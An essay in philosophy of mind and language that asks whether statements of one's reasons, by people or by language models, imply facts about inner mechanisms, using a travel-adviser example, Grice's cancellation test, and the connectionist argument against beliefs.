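# Whether reports of one's own reasons imply facts about inner mechanisms, in people and in language models

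## What a report of one's reasons could tell us about the reporter

A reason report is a first-person statement of why the speaker did, said or concluded something, such as "I sold the car because it kept breaking down". Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about how much such a statement commits the speaker to, especially regarding how their own mind works. The disagreement now extends to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce the same sentences.

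Suppose a travel adviser has a list of ways to get from one city to another, and the train is both first on the list and cheapest. The adviser recommends the train and, when the customer asks why, answers, "I recommended the train because it is cheaper." Suppose a language model, given the same list as text, produces the same recommendation and explanation, word for word. Much of the dispute is about whether the customer learns the same thing in both cases.

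The train's place on the list matters because order sways choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes passers-by who judged articles of clothing laid out in a row. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, people chose the right-most article far more often than chance would predict, none of them mentioned its position, and when asked, virtually all denied that position had mattered.

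Language models show something similar, though very unevenly. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), AI shopping agents chose the first-presented option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% where the products gave them little else to go on. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) compared 17 models with people. Order shifted people's choices by 4 percentage points and price shifted them by 9.4, while cues of this general kind shifted some models' choices by 90 points or more. But *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that list position had nearly no effect on most models, though one older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. So we can't assume that the order of the list influenced the adviser in the example, or rule it out without testing.

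Most customers would not think about the list. They would assume that the adviser believed the train was cheaper, wanted to save them money, and acted on that. Explaining people by what they believe, want and intend is usually called folk psychology. (Philosophers also use the term more narrowly, for a theory of behaviour that the brain supposedly stores and consults, or for the platitudes about the mind that ordinary people accept.) People also use folk psychology to predict behaviour, though some predictions that look like folk psychology may need very little of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes a man who expects a driver to stop at a red light. He might work out what she believes and wants, or he might just know that most drivers stop. People also talk this way about dogs and chess programs, and they may mean it literally and still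 be wrong. The entry leaves open whether people use the same mental equipment on themselves as on others. If they do, the adviser's account of the recommendation may carry no more authority than a colleague's would.

### Three questions about one sentence

The customer can ask what the adviser claimed, whether the claim is true, and what they can infer from the adviser having made it. These questions are easy to confuse, but answering one may not answer the others.

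A sentence's entailments are whatever must be true if the sentence is true. The adviser's claim, for instance, entails that the train is cheaper. A sentence's presuppositions are what the speaker takes for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) explains that they typically survive when someone denies the sentence or turns it into a question. "Did you recommend the train because it is cheaper?" still takes the recommendation for granted. An implicature, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, is something a speaker conveys without saying it and can usually withdraw without contradiction, such as the suggestion that price alone settled the matter.

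That last suggestion is shaky. INFORMS's *Do we really buy those 'Top-Rated' deals when we shop online?* (2018) summarises research by Raluca Ursu, who found that a product's rank affects what shoppers look at but does not necessarily directly affect what they buy. An adviser might likewise read only the top few entries and then choose among them by price, in which case both position and price would have affected the choice.

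The word "reason" is also ambiguous. Philosophers distinguish a normative reason, a consideration that counts in favour of an action, from a motivating reason, the consideration on which the person acted. The low fare counts in favour of the train whether or not it moved the adviser. A customer who hears a good justification can easily mistake it for an account of how the adviser decided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of someone who sees two reasons to hoover early in the morning, that there will be no time later and that it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but acts on only one of them. Listing the reasons that person had would not show which one they acted on.

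The adviser's sentence could be false in two ways. First, the adviser may have misread the list, and the train is not cheaper. The philosophers' stock example is Othello, who kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never took place. His belief in it explains what he did, but there was no such fact for him to act on. An adviser who misread the fare would do better to say "because I thought it was cheaper", which would correctly explain the decision even though the train is not cheaper. Second, the train may really be cheaper, but the adviser recommended it only because it was the top entry, so the sentence gives the wrong reason for the decision.

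A report of one's reasons can be true by luck. Suppose the adviser says "because it is cheaper" to everyone who asks, having noticed that customers like to hear it. On this occasion price did decide the matter, so the report is true. But the adviser would have said the same thing if the order of the list had decided it, so the customer can't tell from the answer which one did.

Suppose the customer thinks at first that either price or list order decided the recommendation, with equal probability. If the adviser would say "cheaper" nine times in ten in either case, hearing it leaves the probability that price decided at 50%. If the adviser would say it nine times in ten when price decided but only three times in ten when order did, that probability rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. The change depends on how much more likely the report is under one explanation than under the other, not on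 whether the report is true this time.

A false report can also be informative. If the adviser chose an option because of its place in the list, saying "because it is cheaper" still suggests that the adviser considers price a respectable reason and expects the customer to accept it. If the adviser misread the fare, the customer learns exactly what the adviser believed. And if an adviser said "cheaper" mostly when *not* going by price, a customer who knew this could infer that price probably wasn't the reason.

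### How a language model answers, and then explains

A few facts about language models are needed before the adviser's sentence can be applied to one.

The model's input is text, which in the example is the list of fares and the customer's request. The program splits this text into pieces, which are words or parts of words, converts them into numbers, and performs a very long series of calculations on them. The intermediate results, called activations, are the nearest thing a model has to inner states. The final result is a probability for every piece of text that could come next. The program picks one, often partly by chance, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. It produces "I recommend the train" this way, one piece at a time. Many current models write out pages of working before answering, and they produce those pages by the same process.

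No programmer writes the procedure a language model uses to recommend trains. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models acquire their own strategies while being trained on large amounts of data, and that developers cannot simply read these strategies from the billions of computations behind each word.

Then the customer asks, "Why did you recommend the train?" The program adds this question to the text so far (the list, the request, the recommendation) and generates more text. Its explanation therefore comes from a new computation, which need not retrace the one that led to "train". The list still shows that the train has the lowest fare, so a stranger reading the transcript might well have written "because it is cheaper". Anthropic suggests that models may learn to explain their arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote. This would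 fit a case in which a model's account of adding 36 and 59 did not match the computation that the researchers traced.

The model may have more than the words to go on when it explains itself. Programs commonly keep some of the numbers they computed for earlier text and reuse them, so information from the original computation could in principle affect the explanation. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does. A person who explains a choice a minute later is also doing something new, but has memories of that minute that no transcript contains.

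### Four things the adviser might be claiming

"Because it is cheaper" is a short phrase, and people have read at least four claims into it.

The dependence claim is that the outcome would have been different if the cited factor had been absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 definition: where *c* and *e* are distinct events that both happened, *e* causally depends on *c* if and only if *e* would not have happened had *c* not happened. In the train example, the claim is that the adviser would not have recommended the train if it had not been cheaper. For processes that involve chance, as a model's choice of words usually does, Lewis later offered a looser version, on which the chance of *e* would have been much lower without *c*. The dependence claim concerns inputs and outputs, so an experimenter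 can test it without looking inside the adviser. The experimenter can raise the train's fare, leave the train at the top of the list, and ask again. A model can be tested this way thousands of times, each time from a fresh start, whereas a human adviser would remember the previous trial.

The inner-cause claim is that a state inside the adviser with the content *the train is cheaper* helped produce the recommendation. In a person, that state might be a belief or a passing thought, whatever those turn out to be made of. In a model, it would be a pattern of activations that carries the fare information and contributes to the word "train". Researchers can sometimes test such a claim directly. Anthropic researchers asked a model for the capital of the state where Dallas is located and found activity corresponding to Texas. When they replaced it with activity corresponding to California, the answer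 changed from Austin to Sacramento.

The discrete-state claim adds that the inner state is a separate item, one that could be present, active or removed on its own. If so, the adviser's belief about the fare could be deleted without changing the adviser's belief about the order of the list. The alternative is that information about the fare is spread through the same machinery that handles everything else the adviser knows about the train, with no part that corresponds to the fare alone. The Dallas result looks like evidence for a separable item, at least for that question, but Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools.

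The method claim is that the adviser reached the result by a particular sequence of steps, as in "I compared all the fares and took the lowest." Saying only "because it is cheaper" is much less specific, since the adviser may instead have remembered that trains usually cost less than flights on that route.

A person could correctly report how he made a choice and still be wrong about what the choice depended on. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a reply to Nisbett and Wilson, draws a related distinction, arguing that critics of introspection have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. Someone who chose the right-most garment might have compared the fabrics just as he said he did, without knowing that the garment's position had biased the comparison.

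The four claims do not form a series, starting with dependence, in which each claim implies the ones before it. If a discrete state helped to produce the recommendation, then some inner state did. But an inner cause does not guarantee dependence, because a backup cause might have produced the same recommendation if the first had been absent.

In a standard example, two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other, seeing her pull the trigger, holds back. Her shot caused the death, but if she had not fired, her partner would have, and the dictator would have died anyway. Now suppose the travel agency pays a bonus for selling whatever stands first on the list. The adviser compares the fares, sees that the train is cheapest and recommends it for that reason, without thinking of the bonus. If the coach had been cheaper, the adviser would have thought of the bonus and recommended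 the train anyway. The thought about price caused the recommendation, even though a different price would not have changed it.

Lewis dealt with such cases by tracing a chain of dependence through the steps in between. The death depends on the bullet in flight, because the second assassin has stood down by then, and the bullet depends on the woman who fired it. The same method works for the adviser, but only if one can observe the steps between the price and the recommendation. An experimenter who merely changes the fare and gets the same recommendation cannot conclude that price played no part in the first recommendation.

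The adviser's recommendation can also depend on price even if no thought about price caused it. Suppose the booking office lists the cheapest fare first and the adviser always recommends the top entry without reading the prices. If the train had cost more than the coach, it would have been lower on the list, and the adviser would not have recommended it.

| What happened | Dependence on price | Inner cause about price | "I compared the fares" |
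|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser compared the fares and would have followed them wherever they led | true | true | true |
| The adviser compared the fares, with the bonus as a backup | false | true | true |
| The adviser took the top entry of a list sorted by fare | true | false | false |
| The adviser took the top entry of a list in no particular order | false | false | false |

The table has no column for the discrete-state claim because the first two rows do not show whether it is true. An adviser could compare fares and make the same recommendation whether or not the adviser's mind contained separable beliefs.

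## What "I think", "I know" and "because" entail and what they only suggest

A customer who hears "I recommended the train because it is cheaper" will usually infer several things the adviser never said. The customer may assume that only price mattered, that the adviser compared all the fares, and perhaps that a belief about the train, somewhere in the adviser's head, caused the recommendation. If hearers add most of this themselves, then an ordinary report of reasons commits the speaker to very little about how minds work, and discoveries about brains or language models will seldom prove one false. The best support for this view comes from a test in the philosophy of language.

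### Taking back a suggestion

In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the British philosopher Paul Grice, who devised the test, imagines someone asking how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank. Another person replies that he is doing well and hasn't been to prison yet. This hints that the friend might be tempted to steal, but the speaker hasn't said so and could add "I don't mean that he's dishonest" without contradiction.

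According to Grice, hearers pick up such hints by assuming that the speaker is cooperating, which includes being truthful, informative, relevant and clear, and working out what the speaker must have had in mind. The speaker can withdraw a hint because it depends on that assumption as well as on the words, but withdrawing an entailment produces a contradiction. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Some athletes smoke" suggests that not all athletes do, but the speaker can add, "Indeed, all do." The speaker can't add "Indeed, none do" without contradiction, because the original sentence entails that at least one athlete smokes.

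Grice used the test against other philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains that someone who says a thing looks red may suggest some doubt about whether it is red, but can cancel the suggestion, and can be speaking truly when there is no reason for doubt. A philosopher who treated the doubt as part of the meaning of "looks" would be confusing what people often suggest by using the word with what it means. Philosophers who find a theory of the mind in "I think" or "because" may be making the same mistake.

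"I left because I was tired" entails that tiredness had something to do with my leaving, since adding "but my tiredness had nothing to do with it" creates a contradiction. That tiredness was the *only* reason is an implicature, since I can add "and also because the bus was due" without contradicting myself. Some philosophers, most famously Jerry Fodor, have argued that the brain stores beliefs in a form rather like sentences. They may be right, but "I think it will rain" doesn't entail this, since adding "but no sentence to that effect is stored in me" would be strange but not contradictory.

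The same test works on the adviser's sentence.

| Added to "I recommended the train because it is cheaper" | Does the speaker contradict themselves? |
|---|---|
| "but price had no bearing on it" | yes |
| "and also because it is quicker" | no |
| "but with the bonus I would have recommended it anyway" | no |
| "but I never compared all the fares" | no |
| "but no separate part of my mind holds the fare" | no |

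So the sentence does not entail the dependence claim, the method claim or the discrete-state claim, at least not in any way that a competent speaker would notice. It is less clear whether it entails the inner-cause claim. "I recommended it because it is cheaper, but I had no idea that it was cheaper" sounds contradictory, since a fact the adviser didn't know can't have been the adviser's reason. The adviser must have taken the price into account somehow, but philosophers dispute whether saying so amounts to naming a cause.

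Allott (2018), in *Conversational implicature*, warns that neither cancellation nor any other usual mark of an implicature is fail-safe. "It is raining, but I don't think it is" sounds as bad as a contradiction, yet both halves could be true. "I went to the bank, but I don't mean the kind with money in it" only clarifies which meaning of "bank" is intended, so a speaker can sometimes take back something that was never an implicature. Silva (2023), in *Rethinking Implicatures*, goes further and denies that conversational implicatures are cancellable at all. The argument about reasons needs only the fact that someone who left because of both tiredness and the bus did leave because of tiredness, which holds even if Silva is right about implicatures.

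### "I think"

If someone says "I think it will rain" and a friend replies "No, it won't", the friend is disagreeing about the weather. The friend doesn't take the speaker's mind to be the subject, even though the sentence is, on its face, a statement about the speaker.

The Oxford philosopher J. O. Urmson based an account of such verbs on this kind of observation in "Parenthetical Verbs" (1952), which Speranza (2012) paraphrases at length in *Grice and Urmson*. Urmson began with the grammatical point that one can say "I suppose that your house is very old", "Your house is, I suppose, very old" or "Your house is very old, I suppose", usually with little difference. "I believe", "I know", "I regret" and "I conclude" can move around in the same way, but verbs and phrases that plainly describe a state of mind cannot. One can say "He is, I regret, unwell", but "He is, I am miserable, unwell"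 is absurd.

Urmson argued that speakers use these verbs to show the hearer how to take the rest of the sentence. Someone who says "I think this is the right road" is saying that it is, while warning the hearer not to rely on it too much. "I guess", "I suspect", "I believe" and "I know" form a rough scale of reliability, and adverbs such as "probably" and "certainly" work in much the same way. His most persuasive example is a messenger in wartime who tells a mother, "I regret that your son is dead." The messenger may have brought the same news to many families and feel nothing in particular. Nobody would call him a liar, because "I regret" marks the news as sad and doesn't report his feelings.

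According to the philosopher Freitag, Urmson concluded that statements about one's own beliefs, used in this way, are not "psychological descriptions", whereas statements about other people's beliefs are. Linguists have kept much of the idea. *Observations on embedding verbs, evidentiality, and presupposition* finds that the clause after "see", "hear" or "discover" also carries the main point, while the verb often indicates where the information came from or how far to trust it.

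"I think" is more than a hedge. If it were only a hedge, it would commit the speaker to nothing about inner states, and the modest view would be easy to defend. But "I think it will rain, but I have no opinion about whether it will" is a contradiction, which would be hard to explain if the first half were purely about the weather. If a speaker says "I think it will rain" and a friend passes on "She thinks it will rain", the friend has described the speaker and seems to have repeated what she said. "I think" also stops being a hedge inside some longer sentences. "If I think it will rain, I take an umbrella" describes how the speaker's opinions affect what she does, not how reliable a forecast is. Urmson allowed for some of this. He was discussing the first person and the present tense, and he accepted that "Well, *I* suppose that it is very old", said in an argument, is a less pure case.

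It is reasonable to conclude that people mostly say "I think" to hedge, but that the sentence still entails that they have the opinion. Having an opinion may not require much to be happening inside them at the time. A speaker in the Gifford Lectures, a series at the Scottish universities, says he has believed for many years that Rome was founded in 753 BC, though he has certainly not been thinking about it all that time. Someone can therefore "think" something, in this sense, even while asleep.

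If an opinion need not be a conscious event, ordinary speakers don't say what else it is. Gall (2014), in *Commonsense Psychology*, argues that everyday talk of beliefs is not a theory, even a rough early one, about states that cause behaviour. Her epigraph is Wittgenstein's remark that "We talk of processes and states and leave their nature undecided." Wittgenstein meant this as a warning, though it sounds like support for the modest view. He thought that once people start talking of mental "states", they have already half decided what to look for, without noticing.

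### "I know"

It is normal to say "I think the train is cheaper, but I may be wrong", whereas "I know the train is cheaper, but it isn't" is a contradiction. People do say "I just knew we'd lose" after their team wins, but they are describing how sure they felt, and few would insist that they had really known.

Because "I know" requires truth, it can't be purely a report on the speaker's inner state. Suppose two advisers read the same train fare on different printed lists, one accurate and the other misprinted. Even if the advisers are alike in every inner respect, only the one with the accurate list knows the fare. A scientist couldn't tell which one from perfect brain scans alone and would also have to check the actual fare.

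Knowledge requires more than truth, since an adviser who guessed correctly didn't know. Urmson put "I know" at the top of his scale, as a signal that the speaker has all the evidence anyone could need. J. L. Austin, another Oxford philosopher, compared it to "I promise" in "Other Minds" (1946). A speaker who says "I know" gives other people his word, and they can blame him if they rely on what he said and it turns out to be false. This explains why people hesitate to say "I know" even when they feel certain. But an adviser can know the fare without telling anyone, while a promise has to be made to somebody, so the comparison describes the use of the phrase better than it describes knowledge.

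"I know" therefore requires more than "I think", but most of the extra requirements concern the fares and the adviser's evidence about them. "I know that the train is cheaper, but no sentence to that effect is stored in me" passes the test as easily as the remark about rain.

### "Because"

Any event has an enormous number of causes, but people explaining it usually mention only one or two. Cheng and Novick (1991) observe that investigators of an air crash are unlikely to blame gravity. They look for a faulty part or a pilot's mistake, although the plane would not have come down without gravity.

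Hilton (1991) argues in *A conversational model of causal explanation* that every "why" question has an unspoken "rather than" built into it, and that people answer by citing whatever differs between the two cases. Asked why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan in 1945 *rather than fighting on with conventional weapons*, someone might mention the lives that would have been lost in an island-by-island campaign. Asked why it dropped the bomb on Japan in 1945 *rather than on North Korea in 1951*, they might say that the United States had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation in 1945. When nobody specifies the contrast, people usually compare the event with what normally happens. For example, they blame a bent rail for a train crash if the train was travelling at its usual speed with its usual load.

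The adviser's answer, "Because it is cheaper", fits this pattern. It is a good answer to "Why the train rather than the coach?", a poor answer to "Why the train rather than letting me drive?" if the customer can't drive, and no answer to "Why did you recommend anything?" A customer who asks "Why the train, then?" could mean any of these questions.

The most important point for the modest view is that an explanation can be unhelpful without being false, and Hilton describes an experiment that separates the two. When a hammer hits a watch and the watch breaks, people naturally say that it broke because the hammer hit it. If they learn that this was a routine test in a watch factory, they prefer to say that the glass had a fault. Hilton found that people told about the factory rated the hammer explanation as less informative, less relevant and less good, but still believed it was true to the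 same degree. In a companion example, a factory worker blames his employer for his lung cancer. Learning that he smokes heavily and that the disease runs in his family did reduce people's belief that the factory had caused the cancer, so the watch result was not due to people confusing the ratings or ignoring context.

Not everyone accepts such a clean separation. Philosophers have often studied conversational habits in order to discount their effects, but *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) argues for putting communication at the centre of the study of explanation. Even so, the people in Hilton's study could distinguish a statement that was not worth making from one that was false.

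Hearers also draw conclusions from which cause a speaker mentions. *Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2021) gives the example of Suzy, who had to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school, and who was strong in one and weak in the other. If she says, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!", most people would guess that anatomy was her weak subject, though she hasn't said that.

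To test this, the researchers showed some people animations in which two balls rolled towards a third, past barriers that let balls through 80% or 20% of the time. Others saw a story about two employees and a motion detector, in which one employee had orders to stay away. Among the 154 people whose answers were analysed, 89% picked the unlikely or forbidden cause as the explanation when both causes were necessary for the outcome, but only 32% did when either would have been enough. People then heard which explanation someone else had chosen and had to work out what that person had seen. They mostly got this right, taking the cause to be the abnormal one when both were necessary and tending to take it to be the normal one when either was enough. The scenes were artificial, with only two possible answers, and nobody was explaining their own behaviour. But the results show that a hearer can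 learn more from a "because" than the sentence entails. The extra information is only suggested, so Suzy could still add "and anatomy was always my best subject" without contradicting herself.

This gives people who report a reason some protection against being wrong. An adviser who read only the top few entries and chose the cheapest of them can truthfully say "because it is cheaper" without mentioning the order of the list. The order was part of the background, like gravity in the air crash. More precise explanations are also more likely to be wrong. Hilton notes that blaming "something about the booster rocket" for the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* was very likely to be true but of little use, and that each more specific diagnosis had a greater chance of being wrong. "Because it is cheaper" is similarly vague about what went on inside the adviser, so it is easier to get right.

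Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers may simply have been selective when they left position out of their explanations. But they went on to deny that position had mattered, which was an explicit claim rather than an implicature. If position did affect their choices, many of those denials were false.

### The sun rose at six

Defenders of the modest view also argue that even when a sentence seems to imply something false about the world, it may be a convenient shorthand. People say "The sun rose at six", though almost all of them know that the sun only appeared to rise because the earth turned.

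Philosophers have read sentences like "The sun rose" in three ways. The first is that the sentence is strictly false, because it requires the sun to move, and people keep using it because it is convenient. The second is that it is loosely true, because speakers use it to convey something accurate even though its literal meaning is false, just as they might say "It's three o'clock" at two minutes past. The third is that it is simply true, because "rose" here means only that the sun came into view above the horizon. Astronomers who disagreed about whether the earth or the sun was at the centre of the universe could agree about that.

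In *Material Beings* (1990), the philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that there are no chairs, only particles arranged in the shape of chairs. But he denied that this contradicts anyone who says "There are two valuable chairs in the next room." He pointed out that Copernicus could deny that the sun moves and still agree that it was cooler in the garden after the sun had moved behind the elms. Merricks (2014), in *Comments on Van Inwagen's "Inside and Outside the Ontology Room"*, holds instead that people who say "I sat on a chair" are saying something false.

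Grice's test counts somewhat against Merricks's reading in the case of the sun, because "The sun rose at six, though of course it was the earth that moved" sounds pedantic but hardly contradictory. The test doesn't help us choose between the other two readings, since a speaker can also follow a loose remark with the exact truth.

Pruss (2019) agrees that ordinary remarks about the sun do not conflict with Copernicus, but says that Copernicus still contradicted what people *believed*. Before Copernicus, most people thought that the sun went round the earth, and they were wrong, even if their remarks about sunrise were all true. The same could hold for minds. Someone who says "I think it will rain" may also believe that thoughts are little sentences in the head. Neuroscience could refute that belief without contradicting the remark about rain.

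The traditional way to show that a phrase is harmless shorthand is to paraphrase it. W. V. Quine, in "On What There Is" (1948), argued that anyone who says that some zoological species can interbreed is committed to the existence of species, unless they can find a paraphrase that doesn't mention them. To avoid a similar commitment to chairs and tables, van Inwagen replaces "Some chairs are heavier than some tables" with a sentence about things arranged chairwise that are heavier than things arranged tablewise. He said that his version describes the same fact, but was careful not to claim that it is what ordinary people mean.

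Quine's method assumes that saying "there is" commits a speaker to the existence of something. Reasonable Faith's *Peter Van Inwagen, Substitutional Quantification, and Ontological Commitment* treats this as an open question about ordinary English. Paraphrase also has a weakness, which the philosopher William Alston pointed out in 1958. If a sentence and its longer paraphrase mean the same thing, it may be that neither carries the commitment or that both do. Some of van Inwagen's critics have made this objection about chairs. They say that particles arranged chairwise *are* a chair, so the paraphrase has not eliminated chairs.

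### Saying that a model "knows"

Many people also explain talk about language models as shorthand. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) notes that people say a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, or that a phone thinks it is in the car park. This does no harm, he says, because nobody takes it seriously enough to tell the watch to get it right next time. The risk of taking such talk seriously is greater with language models, because their conversation is so convincing.

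Shanahan compares Bob, a person, with BOT, an imaginary question-answering program built on a language model. Both tell Alice that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Alice might remark that they both knew it, but Shanahan thinks that only Bob did in the full sense. Bob understands that Alice is asking and wants to know, and he could look at a map or ask someone if she doubted him. BOT's model works out which words are likely to come next, which Shanahan insists is different from knowing geography. For example, knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" is only knowledge about word order, because "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know. Alice could also say that Wikipedia knew where Burundi was, and everyone would understand that she was speaking figuratively.

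Readers took Shanahan to be saying that language models are just next-word predictors and so could never have beliefs. He rejects that interpretation in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), saying that his claims are about how to use words and that the need for caution shrinks as systems gain the ability to see, look things up and act. In his example, a person can look to see whether a pot is full of water, but a program that only exchanges text cannot. Many systems can now do some of these things, so his argument gives less reason for caution about them than about BOT.

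He also admits that the loose way of talking is hard to avoid. "ChatGPT knows you're a computer scientist" is much easier to say than a sentence about how the program's weights dispose it to produce one string of text in response to another. The short sentence is plausibly an abbreviation of the long one, and a computer scientist who said it would probably accept the long version if pressed.

The same move works less well for people talking about themselves, because shorthand stands in for a longer, stricter description, and someone who says "I think it will rain" doesn't have one. Most people know almost nothing about what their neurons are doing, and if a scientist described it to them, few would reply that this was what they had meant. The better comparison is with the last reading of the sunrise, on which the plain sentence is already true and does not stand in for anything. Besides,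 Shanahan's argument concerns what people say about models. Whether a model asserts anything when it produces the words "I know" is a separate question.

### Water and hydrogen

So far the argument has relied on what speakers would recognise as a contradiction. A serious objection is that a statement's truth can depend on facts that speakers don't know. In 1700, nobody knew that water contained hydrogen. Even if someone had explained the word "hydrogen" to them, people would not have found "This is water, but there is no hydrogen in it" contradictory, so the sentence would have passed Grice's test. Yet nothing can be water without hydrogen, so "This is water" could not have been true unless hydrogen was there.

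Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made this point famous in the 1970s. Putnam asked readers to imagine a distant planet where the rivers are full of a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. He said that this liquid would not be water, and would not have been water in 1750 either, when no chemist could have told the difference. On his view, people had always used the word "water" for whatever the stuff in their own rivers really was, even before they knew what it was.

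If Putnam is right, "This is water" entails that hydrogen is present, though no speaker in 1700 could have found that out by thinking about the word. Likewise, "I think it will rain" might require a stored sentence or a particular arrangement of neurons that nobody has yet discovered, and "because" might require a certain kind of mechanism. Passing the cancellation test does not rule out such requirements.

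One reply is that not every word works like "water". "This is a clock, but it has no springs in it" is also free of contradiction, but here there is no hidden requirement to discover. Clocks can run on springs, weights or quartz, because anything that keeps and shows the time is a clock. If "belief" works like "clock", then anything that does what a belief does is a belief, however it is built.

We can test whether "belief" is more like "clock" or "water" by applying Putnam's experiment to it. Suppose surgeons discovered that half of all people store their opinions as something like sentences and the other half do not, though both groups talk and behave in the same way. It would be very strange to conclude that the second group had never thought it would rain, which suggests that "belief" is like "clock". But in 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation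 by looking up every reply in a gigantic list of conversations prepared in advance. Most people feel that such a machine doesn't think anything, however well it talks. So the inner workings may matter, at least enough to rule some out. Intuitions about imaginary or impossible cases are not strong evidence, and they don't settle whether "belief" is like "clock", like "water" or somewhere in between.

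The other reply applies even if "belief" does work like "water". A traveller in 1700 who said "This is water" had no opinion about hydrogen and no evidence for it. A listener could not have learned any chemistry from the remark, even if the traveller was honest and knew a lot about rivers. Chemists discovered that water contains hydrogen by experimenting on it, and only then could anyone work out that each true remark about water had depended on that fact.

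If adding a denial to a sentence produces a real contradiction, the speaker is committed to what they tried to deny. An adviser who says "because it is cheaper" can't also maintain that price had no bearing on the advice. If the denial produces no contradiction, a person can understand the sentence and say it sincerely without having any view about the mechanism. To conclude anything from "because it is cheaper" about how the adviser's mind stores fares, a customer needs a further premise about what having a reason consists in, and support for that premise has to come from something other than the meaning of the adviser's words.

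## Whether reason reports posit separate inner states or only some inner cause

One way to support such a premise is to look beyond single sentences to our general habit of explaining people by what they believe and want. Suppose Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. The story is odd but easy to follow, and in it a belief seems to be something a person can lose without losing any others. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) used stories like this one to argue that if certain models of memory turned out to be right, there would be no such things as beliefs.

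They began with a view they called propositional modularity, which they thought people assume whenever they explain each other. On this view, beliefs and desires are functionally discrete, which means a person can acquire, lose or act on one while the others stay the same. Each also has a content, such as *the keys are in the refrigerator*, and can cause further beliefs and, eventually, behaviour. Beliefs may still depend on one another to some extent. For example, Henry couldn't believe anything about car keys if he had never heard of cars.

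The content of a belief matters because people use it to predict one another. Someone who believes that the train will be late if there is snow in the mountains, and then hears that there is snow, will typically conclude that it will be late. This holds for a commuter and a stationmaster, however little else they have in common. Ramsey and colleagues concluded from this that people who share a belief form a real psychological kind, about which one can state laws.

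### Alice and Inspector Clouseau

In their main example, Alice wants to talk to her research assistant, who she believes is at the office. She also wants to send some e-mail, which she believes she can do from there. Either wish would be enough to make her go. On the common-sense view, she may have gone because of the assistant, the e-mail, or both, and which it was is a question of fact. If she went only because of the assistant, then she also had a wish to send e-mail that played no part in her going on this occasion.

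In the other example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau, the film detective, that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. He could have inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. He may have known for months that the hotel was closed but not thought of it during the interview.

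Henry's nap suggests that people can lose beliefs one at a time. Alice and Clouseau suggest that one belief or desire can produce a result while another that could have produced the same result plays no part. This seems to require two separate things in the person's head, so the cases seem to commit ordinary speakers to the discrete-state claim.

Many psychologists had built models of memory along these lines. In a "semantic network", each remembered fact has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. A modeller can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing anything else. A search through the network might also finish without activating that node, in which case the fact about paws clearly played no part.

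### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues contrasted these models with connectionist networks, small predecessors of the networks inside today's chatbots. A connectionist network consists of simple, connected units. Each unit has a number, its activation, which depends on the activations of the units that feed into it. Each connection has a weight, which determines how much one unit affects the next, and each unit has a bias, which makes it easier or harder to activate. Everything the network has learned is encoded in its weights and biases.

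The authors trained one such network, Network A, to sort sentences about animals into true and false. They wrote each sentence as sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature, so that "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. Sixteen input units took these digits and fed four hidden units, which fed a single output unit. The training set had ten true sentences, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have fins". Backpropagation, a standard learning procedure, adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also correctly classified a few new sentences, such as "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

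If each unit feeds every unit in the next layer, the network stores all of this knowledge in 68 weights and 5 biases. No single number or small group of them is the belief that dogs have fur. The network uses many weights to process each sentence, and it uses each weight for many sentences.

The authors then trained Network B on the same sixteen sentences plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, a modeller would make this change by adding one node. Network B differed from Network A in many places, and no particular group of differences corresponded to the added sentence.

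The extra sentence need not have caused most of the differences between the networks. Networks of this sort usually start from random weights, so two trained on the *same* sixteen sentences would probably differ widely as well. But the variety also helped the authors argue that any number of networks could hold the information that dogs have fur, and that, as far as they could see, a connectionist could find no common feature that would support a law. If brains are like that, the people who believe that dogs have fur are not a natural kind after all.

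Later work has weakened this second point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Laakso and Cottrell (2000) found a way to compare networks with different structures, and that networks trained on the same task developed very similar patterns of activation. So two networks with quite different weights may still share something measurable.

### From the networks to the end of belief

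The whole argument has five steps.

1. When people explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, they treat these as separate states, any one of which may be at work while others are idle.
2. In a network like Network A, no separate part or state represents any single proposition.
3. So, in such a network, it makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition rather than another helped to produce an answer.
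4. If human memory works like Network A, then nothing in people's heads matches what they call beliefs.
5. When nothing in a better theory resembles the things that an older theory described, those things do not exist. So if human memory works like Network A, there are no beliefs.

An adviser who says "because it is cheaper" would then be in much the same position as a villager who blames a witch for a dead cow.

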